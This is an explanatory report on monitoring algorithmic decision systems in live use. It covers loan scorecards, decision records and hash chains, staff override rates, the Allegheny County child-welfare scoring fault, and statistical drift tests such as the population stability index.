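# Monitoring Algorithmic Decision Systems in Use: The Options and What Each Reveals

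## What does it mean to monitor a decision algorithm in use?

An algorithmic decision system consists of software that makes decisions about individual cases, or prepares them with a score or recommendation, and the people and rules that act on the software's output. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, public agencies to choose which benefit claims to investigate, hospitals to pick patients for follow-up, and online platforms to select who sees a housing advertisement. A system's operator is the organisation that uses it on real cases. The developer that built it is often a different organisation.

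A monitor is any procedure, automatic or human, that repeatedly measures an algorithmic decision system while it is in use. A program that compares this week's loan applications with last year's is a monitor, and so is a clerk who rereads fifty refusals every month. Operators need monitors partly because these systems can fail without producing an error message. Many use machine learning, in which a computer derives the scoring rule from past cases, and such a rule can keep returning valid-looking answers even as they get worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, calls these silent failures.

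### One loan application

A woman applies for a car loan. The bank collects facts about her (the inputs), such as her income, debts and payment history. A scorecard gives points for each fact and adds them up. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) describes a process in which the total leads to a preliminary risk rating from 1 (low risk) to 15 (high), which a loan officer can adjust before the bank uses it to decide. The bank normally refuses applicants rated above a certain threshold, say 10. If it approves her, she either repays the loan or fails to.

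A case's outcome is what later turns out to be true of it. For loans, the outcome of interest is usually default. Each bank's modelling team defines default for itself, but according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), it usually means three missed payments within twelve months.

The bank can attach a monitor at any point on this path:

- It can check the inputs for missing or impossible values, and compare this month's applicants with the people whose records went into building the scorecard.
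- It can track the scores. If the share of applicants rated 12 or worse doubles between March and April, something has changed, though the scores alone won't reveal what.
- It can count the applications on each side of the threshold, and log who moved the threshold and when.
- It can count overrides, meaning human decisions that depart from the system's recommendation. Most financial institutions already do this for their wholesale ratings (those of companies and other large borrowers), according to *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012), and typically step in when the override rate leaves a range that they fixed beforehand.
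- It can compare outcomes with predictions. Suppose a lender takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default probability of 5%. Five defaults within the year would fit the prediction, and a number far from five would count against the scorecard. The lender has to wait out the twelve months before it can do the sum.

In practice, people also intervene before the scorecard produces its rating, as *Managers versus Machines* notes, and the data behind that study did not capture this step. A bank that counts only the adjustments made after scoring would miss it too. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes another example, from child welfare services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A call worker who takes a report about a child looks at a risk score and decides whether to open an investigation. If the score for the risk of removal from the home is 18 or higher, the worker needs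 a supervisor's approval to leave the report uninvestigated. A monitor that counts only final decisions therefore cannot separate the effects of the tool, the worker and the supervisor. The tool also displayed no score for 7.5% of reports in the period studied, because workers see scores only when there is enough information. A monitor of scores would not cover those families.

Most monitoring in practice covers only part of the path. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, any AI agents built on it, the computing infrastructure, and the business process that uses the results. None of their 94 sources covers all five, and only eight cover four. The count somewhat understates coverage, because a plain scorecard has no agents and so only four layers to watch. Still, most attention goes to the model, and an operator who buys one monitoring product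 should probably assume that it leaves some of the path unwatched.

### Right and wrong decisions, and drift

Counting errors properly requires knowing the outcome of every case, including those the system would have refused. In an invented example, a lender receives 100 loan applications, approves them all, and sets the model's recommendations aside for a year.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
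| Model flagged as a bad risk | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Model passed | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The nine people whom the model flagged and who repaid are false positives. The four whom it passed and who defaulted are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who should not have been, here 9 of 90, or 10%. The model was right in 87 cases of 100, a figure the lender might prefer to report, but lending to everybody would have been right in 90. Whether the model is worth having depends on how much harm each error does and to whom. A false negative costs the lender money, whereas a false positive denies a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it.

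Drift is a change over time in the cases a system receives, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Either kind can make a table like the one above unreliable, and the two look very different to the bank.

Suppose that next year more people with weak payment histories apply, so that 20 of 100 would default. The model still distinguishes the groups as well as before, flagging 60% of future defaulters and 10% of the rest. It now flags 20 people, 12 correctly and 8 wrongly, and misses 8 defaulters. Errors rise from 13 to 16, but the bank has a warning within weeks because the number of flags rises from 15 to 20.

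Now suppose instead that the applicants look the same on paper as last year's, but a large local employer closes and some people who would once have repaid cannot. The model still flags 15. If 20 people default and only 7 of them are among the flagged, the model makes 8 false positives and 13 false negatives, 21 errors in all, and nothing in the inputs or scores has moved. The bank finds out when the payments stop. Naveed and colleagues found only two sources that monitor for a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, while changes in the inputs were among the things that their sources monitored most often. (The statistical tests for the various kinds of drift come with the discussion of inputs and outputs.)

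When a monitor detects a change, someone still has to work out what caused it. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website that predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, and an alarm goes off. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the right response is to wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or somebody may have changed a data format, making the numbers wrong. The alarm is the same in all three cases, so an engineer needs error logs, the marketing calendar and some knowledge of the market to tell them apart.

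### Why a test before release is not enough

Drift is the best-known reason why a system that passed its tests can disappoint later. There are at least three others.

People respond to an algorithm's outputs. Loan officers may start to rely on the rating, and applicants may learn which answers score well. The operator's response can also change the outcome. If the bank phones a borrower whom the model flagged and agrees to an easier payment plan, she may not default, and the prediction then looks like a mistake in the records. Researchers call this effect of a prediction on its own outcome performativity. No test on historical data can include it, because nobody had acted on the prediction at the time.

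Software also changes, sometimes outside the model itself. For instance, a data supplier might start to record unknown incomes as zero, and the scorecard would then score those people as if they had no income.

People can also use a model in ways its developers did not intend. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) is unusually explicit about the limits of its model. Lenders should use it only for car loans, and only for customers who score above 660 on an existing credit score for such loans. Its outputs rank applicants from safer to riskier, but the way the developers weighted the data means they are not probabilities of default. If a manager applied the model to credit cards, or read an output of 0.05 as a 5% chance of default, the model would still produce a number, but the tests would not have covered that use. The US Federal Reserve warns in its *supervisory guidance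 on model risk management* that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies or misuses it.

Tests before release are still useful. An earlier review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), treats monitoring as an extension of testing, which seems right.

### Evaluation, audit and monitoring

An evaluation before release takes place at one point in time, under controlled conditions, and helps someone decide whether to put the system into use. Monitoring uses live cases and continues for as long as the system is in use. As Leest and colleagues point out, it must also work within the limits on computing power and response time of a system that is serving people.

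A periodic audit falls between the two. The auditor examines a system already in use, but at intervals, and usually measures it against a standard or law. Suppose a bank has an audit every January and the supplier starts sending zero incomes in March. The bad refusals would go undetected for ten months, whereas a simple count of zeros would have triggered an alarm within a day or so. But an auditor with time to read documents and interview staff might question whether the bank should be using a particular input at all, an issue the count would never reveal.

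"Continuous" monitoring need not happen in real time. Naveed and colleagues found monitors that run in real time, monitors that run on a schedule, and monitors that do both. If outcomes take twelve months to arrive, checking the algorithm against them every hour wastes computation.

### NIST's map of purposes

In March 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published the fullest official attempt to organize this field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It sorts monitoring into six categories by purpose. The paper focuses mainly on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, but treats the concepts as relevant to other kinds of machine learning. The car-loan examples below are illustrations that do not come from NIST.

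| Category | NIST's question | A check on the car-loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Compare defaults with predictions |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Record outages and slow responses |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Ask loan officers what they take a rating to mean |
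| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Look for batches of forged applications |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Check that refusal letters meet legal requirements |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Follow whether whole districts lose access to credit |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues admit. Unequal treatment of groups, which matters a good deal in decisions about loans and benefits, has no category of its own. In the report it comes up under large-scale impacts, where a workshop participant asked how to tell whether some groups suffer more of the harm. For a lender, it could equally belong under functionality or compliance.

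The report draws on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the last had 157 people. The report gives a total of over 250, but these figures add up to 216. Staff began with 23 papers and a draft set of categories. They also collected suggestions for the categories from three language models, then revised the draft after participants commented. Two reviewers sorted the statements into the final categories. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes.

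The report is therefore good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but weak evidence of how well any particular monitor works. Practitioners agreed on the need for monitoring, but Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still "nascent". One participant remarked that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Another asked how monitoring differs from an audit, so the distinction drawn above is a working one that the field has not settled.

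The review by Naveed and colleagues found something similar in different material. Of 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation of it, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live use. Most of the 45 are the websites of tool makers, who have little reason to publish disappointing results, so the figure may reflect marketing more than the tools themselves. Still, an operator choosing among the tools has very little evidence to go on. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, a November 2026 bulletin, still lists monitoring and evidence collection as future work ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI).

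### How the methods differ

Knowing NIST's purposes isn't enough to choose a method, because several methods can serve the same purpose. The methods differ in what they observe, how soon they give a result, who needs access to what, and what they cost.

How soon a monitor can report depends largely on what it observes. The bank can check inputs within minutes of an application and compare scores within days, but defaults take up to a year to appear. The early measurements are indirect. A change in the scores does not establish that the decisions have become worse, and they can become worse without such a change, as in the employer example.

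Not everyone who might monitor a system has access to the same information. The bank has the applications and repayment records, while the developer may have the model but not know what happened to the borrowers. An outside researcher has none of these, and must send in test cases, ask applicants about their experience, or persuade the bank or developer to grant access. Participants in the NIST workshops complained of "information asymmetry in monitoring", and some doubted how far anyone could trust a company's checks on itself.

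Monitoring also costs money, and for a scorecard more of it goes on staff than on computing. Naveed and colleagues found that software does most of the detecting, while staff still set up the monitors and investigate the alarms. A more sensitive monitor will miss fewer failures but take up more staff time with false alarms, where nothing relevant has changed. Nineteen of the 94 sources report difficulty with such trade-offs. According to participants in the NIST workshops, some organisations may skip monitoring altogether because of the expense.

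Privacy risks are harder to quantify. Storing more about each application lets a later investigator reconstruct more of what happened, but it also means a leak could expose more. Rao and colleagues add that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent. An outside group checking a bank's refusals would need the incomes and debts of rejected applicants, who gave the bank that information to get a car loan.

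## What do decision records and staff overrides show?

A decision record is the stored entry for one case. Most other monitoring methods use these records, since a bank can't compare this month's ratings with last year's, or predicted defaults with actual ones, unless it kept the earlier ratings and the predictions. Records also let someone trace how a single decision came about.

### What a record has to hold

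Suppose the woman who applied for a car loan earns 2,400 euros a month. In March, a fault at the bank's data supplier changes her recorded income to zero. The scorecard gives her a 12, and the bank refuses applicants who score above 10. The loan officer's screen shows "high risk" but not her income, and he refuses the loan. She complains, a manager grants the loan in October, and she repays it. To reconstruct the March decision, the bank needs six things.

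| Field | What happens if the bank did not store it |
|---|---|
| Inputs as the scorecard received them | Staff find 2,400 on her application form, rescore her at 8, and cannot explain the 12 |
| Version of the scorecard and threshold | The bank has since changed both, and a rerun on the new ones says little about March |
| Output | Nobody can tell whether the officer followed the rating or overrode it |
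| What the officer saw | Investigators may blame him for missing a zero that never appeared on his screen |
| Final action | The bank has to assume that a 12 led to a refusal, so it cannot count overrides |
| Link to the outcome | Her repayments sit in another database, and nobody connects them with the 12 |

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, stress that an operator should record what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure. For example, officers might type in a guess whenever an applicant leaves the income box empty, a practice that wouldn't appear in the manual.

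Version details are particularly easy to lose. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes firms whose version details are scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads. Its examples are language-model systems, but a bank that buys its scorecard from one company and its data from another probably has a similar problem. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the unsolved problems of monitoring.

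The six fields are enough to retrace a decision, but a person who wants to challenge it needs more. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, derives ten questions that a record should answer by considering what a reader could no longer do if each answer were missing. The reader should be able to explain the decision, know how far anyone may rely on it, repeat it, and challenge it. For the loan, the record would also need the reason for the refusal, where to appeal, and a note of what the refusal does not establish. Without the note, another department might later read "high risk" as a suspicion of fraud.

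A decision record can have every required section and still contain almost no information. Brandes took three invented records and made 164 faulty copies, each with one defect. An automatic format check caught all 51 copies that lacked a required section but none of the other 113, which included copies with blank answers. He chose the defects himself, so the counts illustrate a weakness but don't measure how common it is. He also examined 25 real statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content. The official format has no field for four of the ten answers he looked for, including how to challenge the decision, and only two statements gave any of those four in their free text. A language model did the grading and Brandes checked it, but there was no independent second coder.

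### Making later edits visible

A bank facing a lawsuit might be tempted to alter its old records in its favor. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the hash. In a chain, the computer calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash.

A toy version multiplies the previous digest by 3, adds the applicant's rating, and keeps the last two digits. If the starting value is 10 and three applicants have ratings of 12, 7 and 9, the digests are 42, 33 and 08. If somebody changes the 12 to a 9, the first digest should be 39, but the file still has 42, which reveals the edit. Replacing the 42 with 39 only moves the mismatch to the second entry, whose digest should now be 24. With this toy rule, a forger could easily find other edits that leave the digests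 unchanged. Ojewale and colleagues' software uses SHA-256, a standard function for which nobody knows a practical way to do that.

A forger who controls the whole file can still recalculate all the digests after the edit. The toy chain would then read 39, 24 and 81 and pass inspection unless someone outside the bank had kept the old final digest, 08. Deleting the latest entries would also go unnoticed without that outside copy, because a shortened chain is still valid. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that replaying the chain reveals truncation, but for entries missing from the end, this seems to be true only if the checker knows where the chain should end. They also propose lodging digests with an external timestamping service, which makes tampering detectable for entries up to the last digest lodged.

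An intact chain can still contain entries that were false when the operator wrote them, such as the woman's zero income. It also doesn't reveal cases that never entered the log, such as an applicant whom an officer turned away by phone. Brandes constructed a false record that passes all his automatic checks, and argues that establishing the truth requires evidence from outside the record, either the documents it cites or a second record by a party the decision-maker does not control. The bank could, for instance, compare fifty records a month with the applicants' payslips.

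For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Eighty-seven said their organisation automatically records information about its system, 16 said it had found problems in its records, and 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described colleagues who made mass changes to fit their performance targets and reversed them after the audit. A hash chain would expose those changes, but it would not stop a clerk from entering events late or putting them in a flattering category. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and reported on their own workplaces, so the figures are only a rough guide.

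### Detail against privacy

Detailed records can expose staff as well as applicants. In the same survey, 47% of respondents said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one complained of an "Orwellian feeling". Record-keeping may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure, because an officer who expects to answer for each override may stop overriding.

An operator can limit the exposure in several ways, and each costs it some of what the records were for.

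Sampling means keeping full records for only some cases. A bank that receives 20,000 applications a year and keeps full records for 5% of them has 1,000 records, which is enough to estimate how often incomes are missing. But if a fault affects only 20 applicants, there is about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none of them is in the sample. If an applicant complains, there is only a 5% chance that the bank kept her full record.

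Aggregation means storing totals, such as the number of applicants at each rating per month. Totals reveal little about any individual unless the groups are very small, but the bank can't use them to rescore applicants.

An operator can keep detailed records but restrict who can read them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a general log that holds hashes and redacted summaries, with references to fuller records under stricter control. Hashing protects simple facts such as income poorly unless the operator mixes in a secret value, because anyone who knows the method can hash every plausible income and see which one matches. Cobbe, Lee and Singh say the operator should also log who opens the records.

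Limited retention means deleting records after a set time. A bank that deletes its loan records after six months can never compare them with a full year of repayments. It could delete names and free text early and keep ratings for longer. Operators don't always know what the law asks of them here. One respondent to the survey by Chappidi and colleagues believed that data protection law and other rules demand "endless retention", whereas keeping data only as long as necessary is a common data protection principle. (The EU's AI Act separately includes a duty of automatic logging for high-risk systems.)

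Deleting data too readily can make monitoring impossible. Chappidi and colleagues mention a police face recognition system that deleted the images of people it did not recognise, to protect their privacy. The deletions hindered an assessment of whether the system was fair.

Full records with restricted access seem the best of these options for decisions that people can contest. Sampling and totals suit questions about rates, where no single applicant needs an answer.

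### What an override rate can mean

Once records hold both the recommendation and the final action, overrides are easy to count long before any loan defaults, but the count can be interpreted in more than one way.

A rising override rate may mean that the system has got worse, for instance because a data feed broke. It may also mean that staff saw the system make one conspicuous mistake and stopped trusting it, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Or the bank may have lowered its threshold from 10 to 9, so the scorecard now refuses more borderline applicants whom officers were always inclined to accept.

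A falling override rate could equally reflect a better model, a heavier workload, or new staff who have never done the job without a score. A rate close to zero may mean that the recommendations are excellent, that staff follow them blindly (automation bias), or that overrides require so much paperwork that staff avoid them. Staff may also be adjusting the inputs until they get the rating they want, which leaves no override to count.

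Even a steady rate can hide very different behaviour. In this invented example, two offices each receive 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong.

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 8 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 10% | 4 |
| Office B | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 10% | 18 |

If both offices had accepted every system output, each would have made 10 wrong decisions. Both overrode the system at the same rate, but office A's staff removed more than half of the errors, while office B's staff nearly doubled them.

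The override rate doesn't reveal bias either. Officers might waive refusals mostly for applicants who resemble themselves. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites Albright's (2019) study of Kentucky bail decisions, in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was black. This contributed to a wider racial gap in detention after the state introduced the scores. Breaking overrides down by group and by direction (harsher or more lenient than the recommendation) would show such a pattern, though explaining it would still require reviewing the cases.

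Finding out which overrides were right is harder than counting them. When an officer approves an applicant whom the scorecard recommended refusing, the bank eventually learns whether she repays, but when he refuses one whom it recommended approving, the bank never learns whether she would have repaid. This is called the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. An operator can have a second person review a random selection of cases without seeing the first decision. The selection should include cases where staff followed the recommendation, because all nine errors that office B missed are in such cases.

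### The miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

A fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool gave researchers an unusual opportunity to study overrides of incorrect scores. The county introduced the tool in August 2016. For each child in a report, one model estimates the chance of another report and a second estimates the chance of removal from the home. The tool converts these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and displays the highest. It flags any report with a removal score of 18 or more, and call workers need a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged report.

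Some of the database queries that fed the live tool wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a history of contact with child services could look as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova) later recalculated the inputs and scores from the county's data. Most displayed scores equalled the recalculated score or came very close to it, but others were much too high or too low. The study excluded reports without a score, reports the county must investigate by law, and reports on families already under investigation, leaving 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

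The tool changed which reports workers investigated. They investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after its introduction, but among reports with a recalculated removal score of 18 or more, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The next table gives the researchers' results for reports where the displayed score can be compared with the recalculated one.

| Reports, by what the worker saw | Share investigated |
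|---|---|
| Flagged as needing approval to drop, all | 66% |
| Flagged, but only because of the fault | 57% |
| Displayed score 11 to 15, recalculated score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11 to 15, all others | about 30% |

Workers evidently relied on more than the displayed score, because otherwise the second row would match the first and the last two rows would match each other. They were best at spotting families whose risk the tool had understated. The researchers found no such clear pattern for overstated scores, except among the highest scores.

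The model can be wrong even with correct inputs, so what happened after a social worker visited is a better test than the recalculated score. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest. This supports the workers' judgement, although it covers only the families they chose to investigate.

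However, some recalculated inputs reflect facts that the county updated after the call, such as which adult it regarded as the perpetrator. If those facts came from an investigation, the workers may look more perceptive than they were. The researchers expect these updates to matter less than the false zeros.

A simple count of overrides might not have revealed the fault. Workers dropped 34% of all flagged reports and 43% of those flagged in error. If, for example, one in ten flagged reports was an error, the fault would have raised the override rate from 33% to 34%, a change that a supervisor would be unlikely to notice.

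Recalculating the scores is far more sensitive, but what it detects depends on where the inputs come from. If the county had rerun the model on the inputs the tool had received, it would have got the same wrong scores, because the zeros were already in them. Such a rerun can detect a fault in the scoring software or the wrong model version. To find a broken query, someone has to fetch the facts again from the source database, preferably as they stood on the day of the call, and compare them with the stored inputs one by one. The researchers made this comparison, and the worst mismatches show which queries need repair. An operator could do the same every night for a few hundred cases.

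The study would also have been impossible if the county had not kept the scores that workers actually saw. The researchers could not reproduce the fault afterwards, so they could not work out which wrong scores it would have generated for earlier reports.

### When people catch errors and when they don't

The researchers suggest that the Allegheny workers did well because they could still open the full administrative records, where the family's history was correct, and because they had learned the job before the tool existed. The study is retrospective, so it can't establish how much either factor helped. The result may not last as experienced workers leave.

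In work by Sele and Chugunova, human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, the reverse of the Allegheny pattern. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, cites this finding and connects it with mechanical oversight, where staff have little real discretion.

Most of the other recent evidence comes from courts. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, explains that a judge may depart from a risk score because the sentence also has to reflect the gravity of the crime, and that it would be a mistake to count this as a bad prediction. Call workers may also depart from a score for reasons other than prediction, because they have to consider how many investigations the agency can carry out.

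Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found a way to evaluate judges' overrides despite missing outcomes. The courts they studied assigned cases to judges at random, so strict and lenient judges received similar defendants. Outcomes among the people lenient judges released are therefore evidence about similar people strict judges detained. The judges differed a good deal, and some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. A single override rate for a whole court would average these judges with the rest.

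Sometimes a tool's recommendations are worse than the decisions people make without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), whose work the same review summarises, compared judges' unaided cash bail decisions with the recommendations of a widely used risk tool and found that the recommendations had a higher rate of false positives. In such a court, pressing judges to override the tool less often would make decisions worse.

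Staff responses to a system can also change over time. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Stevenson (2018) found that Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Monitoring only the first few months would have made the tool look like a lasting success. The book also lists conditions that allow staff to use their override power in practice. Staff must know they have this power, and they need to see the system's confidence and limits when they make a decision. Their training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong, and the extra time it takes to override must not hurt their careers.

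The training cases could also be used to measure how well staff catch false ratings. If a bank puts twenty applications with deliberately false ratings into a training exercise and an officer catches three, the bank has an estimate of his detection rate, which it couldn't get from his override rate on live cases. He may be more alert in an exercise than in his daily work, so the result is probably closer to the best he can do than to what he usually does.

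## What can be learned from inputs and outputs before outcomes are known?

Until outcomes are known, a bank can monitor only its applications and ratings. In *Challenges in Live Monitoring of Machine Learning Systems*, Baier and Dragiev (2021) give the long wait for payment outcomes as a reason to compare live inputs with the model's training data. How much this comparison reveals depends on what has changed.

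### Three kinds of change

As described earlier, the mix of cases can change, and so can the relation between inputs and outcome. The outcome can also become more or less common. Researchers usually call these three changes data drift, concept drift and label shift, though usage varies.

Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, separate data drift from concept drift with a basic rule of probability:

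P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Here x stands for an applicant's inputs and y for the outcome. P(x) is the mix of applicants, and P(y | x) is the chance of default for an applicant with inputs x. Before outcomes are known, a bank can observe only x, so it can detect a change in P(x) but not in P(y | x). A change in either can change the overall default rate.

Outputs can reveal a change in the default rate if the bank also assumes that defaulters still look like earlier defaulters, and repayers like earlier repayers. The model from the first section flags 60% of future defaulters and 10% of everyone else, so if a share p of applicants will default, it flags 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) of them. A flag rate of 15% then implies that p is 10%, and a flag rate of 20% implies that p is 20%. Lipton, Wang and Smola's black box shift detection relies on the same reasoning and assumption. The assumption failed when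 the large employer closed. The model flagged 15% of applicants, so the formula would have given a default rate of 10%, but the actual rate was 20%.

### Missing, stale and impossible values

The simplest checks look for values that can't be right, such as a negative income or a date of birth in the future. Others check that two fields agree, such as a postcode and its region, or that someone with a salary also has an employer. A range check has to accept an income of zero because some applicants have none, so the bank also needs to count how many zeros arrive each day.

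Stale data is harder to spot because every value looks plausible. If the table of applicants' existing debts stopped updating in March, the values the system read in June would still have the right format and range. The bank would have to check when the table last changed.

The number of bad values is a poor guide to which fault to repair first. A fault can blank out a whole group of columns with little effect on a model, while a short delay in updating one other input can do serious damage (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*). Alarm thresholds are often informal. In their earlier survey, Leest and colleagues describe engineers who set a limit by judgement, such as a ten per cent change in the share of premium accounts, and record the reason only in chat messages or personal notes.

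### Comparing one variable at a time

Banks most often compare distributions with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a variable into bands and calculates the share of cases in each band, both when the bank built the scorecard and now. If the old share of band j is q_j and the new share is P_j, then

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j)

Suppose the shares of applicants in three score bands move from 50/30/20 per cent to 40/30/30.

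| Score band | Old share | New share | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. The value here is well below 0.1, yet the high-risk band grew by half. If the bank receives 20,000 applications a year and refuses everyone in that band, refusals rise from 4,000 to 6,000.

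Other measures can lead to a different conclusion about the same shift. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* describes a measure by Du Pisanie and Visagie that takes the largest relative change in any band, here 50%, and compares it with a limit the bank chooses according to how much a bad scorecard could cost it. This measure is sensitive to changes in small bands, because a band that grows from 1% to 1.5% of applicants also gives 50%. The review proposes another measure, based on effect sizes, with a suggested limit of 0.1. For the three score bands it comes to 0.15, which exceeds that limit even though the same shift passes another published rule.

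The PSI rule also does not account for the number of cases. Yurdakul and Naranjo, whose work the review discusses, show that chance alone produces larger PSI values when samples are smaller or there are more bands. With three bands and a fixed baseline, chance would push the PSI above about 6/m one time in 20, where m is the number of new cases. For 100 applicants that limit is 0.06, so a PSI of 0.063 is barely distinguishable from chance. For 10,000 applicants the limit is 0.0006, and the same PSI is overwhelming evidence of a change.

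Relying on statistical significance creates the opposite problem, because a test can raise an alarm over a change that few bankers would care about. In the review's example of 100,000 customers, the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks at the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gives a p-value of 0.15%, meaning there would be a 0.15% chance of a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed.

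PSI values close to a threshold are unreliable as well. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) repeatedly simulated the same change in one variable. The average PSI was above the 0.25 threshold, but 27.5% of the simulated data sets had a PSI below it. The PSI also becomes infinite if a band is empty in either sample.

The PSI seems useful as a rough screen if someone also looks at the bands. A bank would do better to decide first how large a rise in refusals it wants to detect, and then set the limit to match.

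### Training a classifier to tell old cases from new

Checks on single variables miss changes in how variables combine. Suppose half of last year's applicants had a permanent job and half owned a home, with no connection between the two. This year the shares are the same, but everyone with a permanent job owns a home and nobody else does. The population stability index (PSI) is zero for both variables, although the mix of applicants has changed.

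A classifier two-sample test can detect a change in the inputs. A bank, for example, can mix old and new applications, label each by its period, and train a second model to guess the period from the inputs. It then tests that model on applications not used in training. If nothing has changed, about half the guesses should be right. With 200 test applications, 100 from each period, at least 110 guesses would be correct by chance about 9% of the time, and at least 120 about 0.3% of the time. The bank has to remove dates and customer numbers first, because the model could use them to identify the period even if the applications were otherwise similar.

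Other two-sample tests calculate a distance between the old and new data. The earth mover's distance measures how much the cases in one set would have to be moved to match the other. To judge whether a distance is unusually large, analysts often shuffle the old and new cases hundreds of times and recalculate it, which takes a lot of computing time when there are many cases. Tan and colleagues at American Express split the data into batches instead. They measure the distance from each batch of new cases to a batch of training data, do the same for older cases, and test whether the two sets of distances differ. The main part of the computing time grows with the cube of the number of cases, so splitting 5,000 cases into 50 batches of 100 cuts the computation for one comparison by a factor of about 2,500. Batching also avoids the shuffling. In their simulations, it detected more drift than the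 alternatives for the same computing time, but they tested it only on artificial data.

### Scores and approval rates

A bank can apply all of these tests to its model's scores instead of the inputs. One score is easier to follow than 200 variables, and it gives most weight to the inputs that affect decisions. The scores contain no new facts about the applicants, because the model calculates them from the inputs.

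Tracking only the average score is simple, but it can miss changes in the applicants. If their incomes fall while their payment histories improve, for example, the two changes may cancel out and leave the average where it was.

Approval rates depend on the threshold and staff decisions as well as the scores. If scores are stable but the bank's approvals fall from 80% to 70%, the threshold may have changed, or officers may have started to override more approvals. If scores and approvals move together, the cause is probably a change in the applicants or the data. Plotting scores, recommendations and final decisions separately helps distinguish these causes.

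### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

Most tests of drift monitors use simulated changes, but COVID-19 provided a real one. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, before and after the disease emerged. A model scored each image for 14 findings. The researchers tracked the model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranked patients with a finding above patients without one (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). They also compared old and new images using a compressed version of each image, the model's outputs, or both.

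The AUROC hardly changed during the first wave. The monitor that combined images and outputs detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the wave, though with a delay.

This alarm may still matter, because a stable average can hide larger changes in individual results. When the researchers artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, while results for individual findings changed more. A model may also have no category for a new disease, and Kore and colleagues warn that it could then label a sick patient as normal.

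In further experiments with artificial changes, the monitors were more sensitive to some changes than to others. With 4,000 images in each comparison, the combined monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. Sensitivity also depended on sample size. When the researchers raised the share of men, the monitor detected a 40% increase with 4,000 images, but with 500 images it detected none of the increases they tried. A small radiology provider might need months to take 4,000 X-rays. Monitoring outputs alone worked nearly as well as the combined method, which is useful for hospitals that can't easily process the images a second time.

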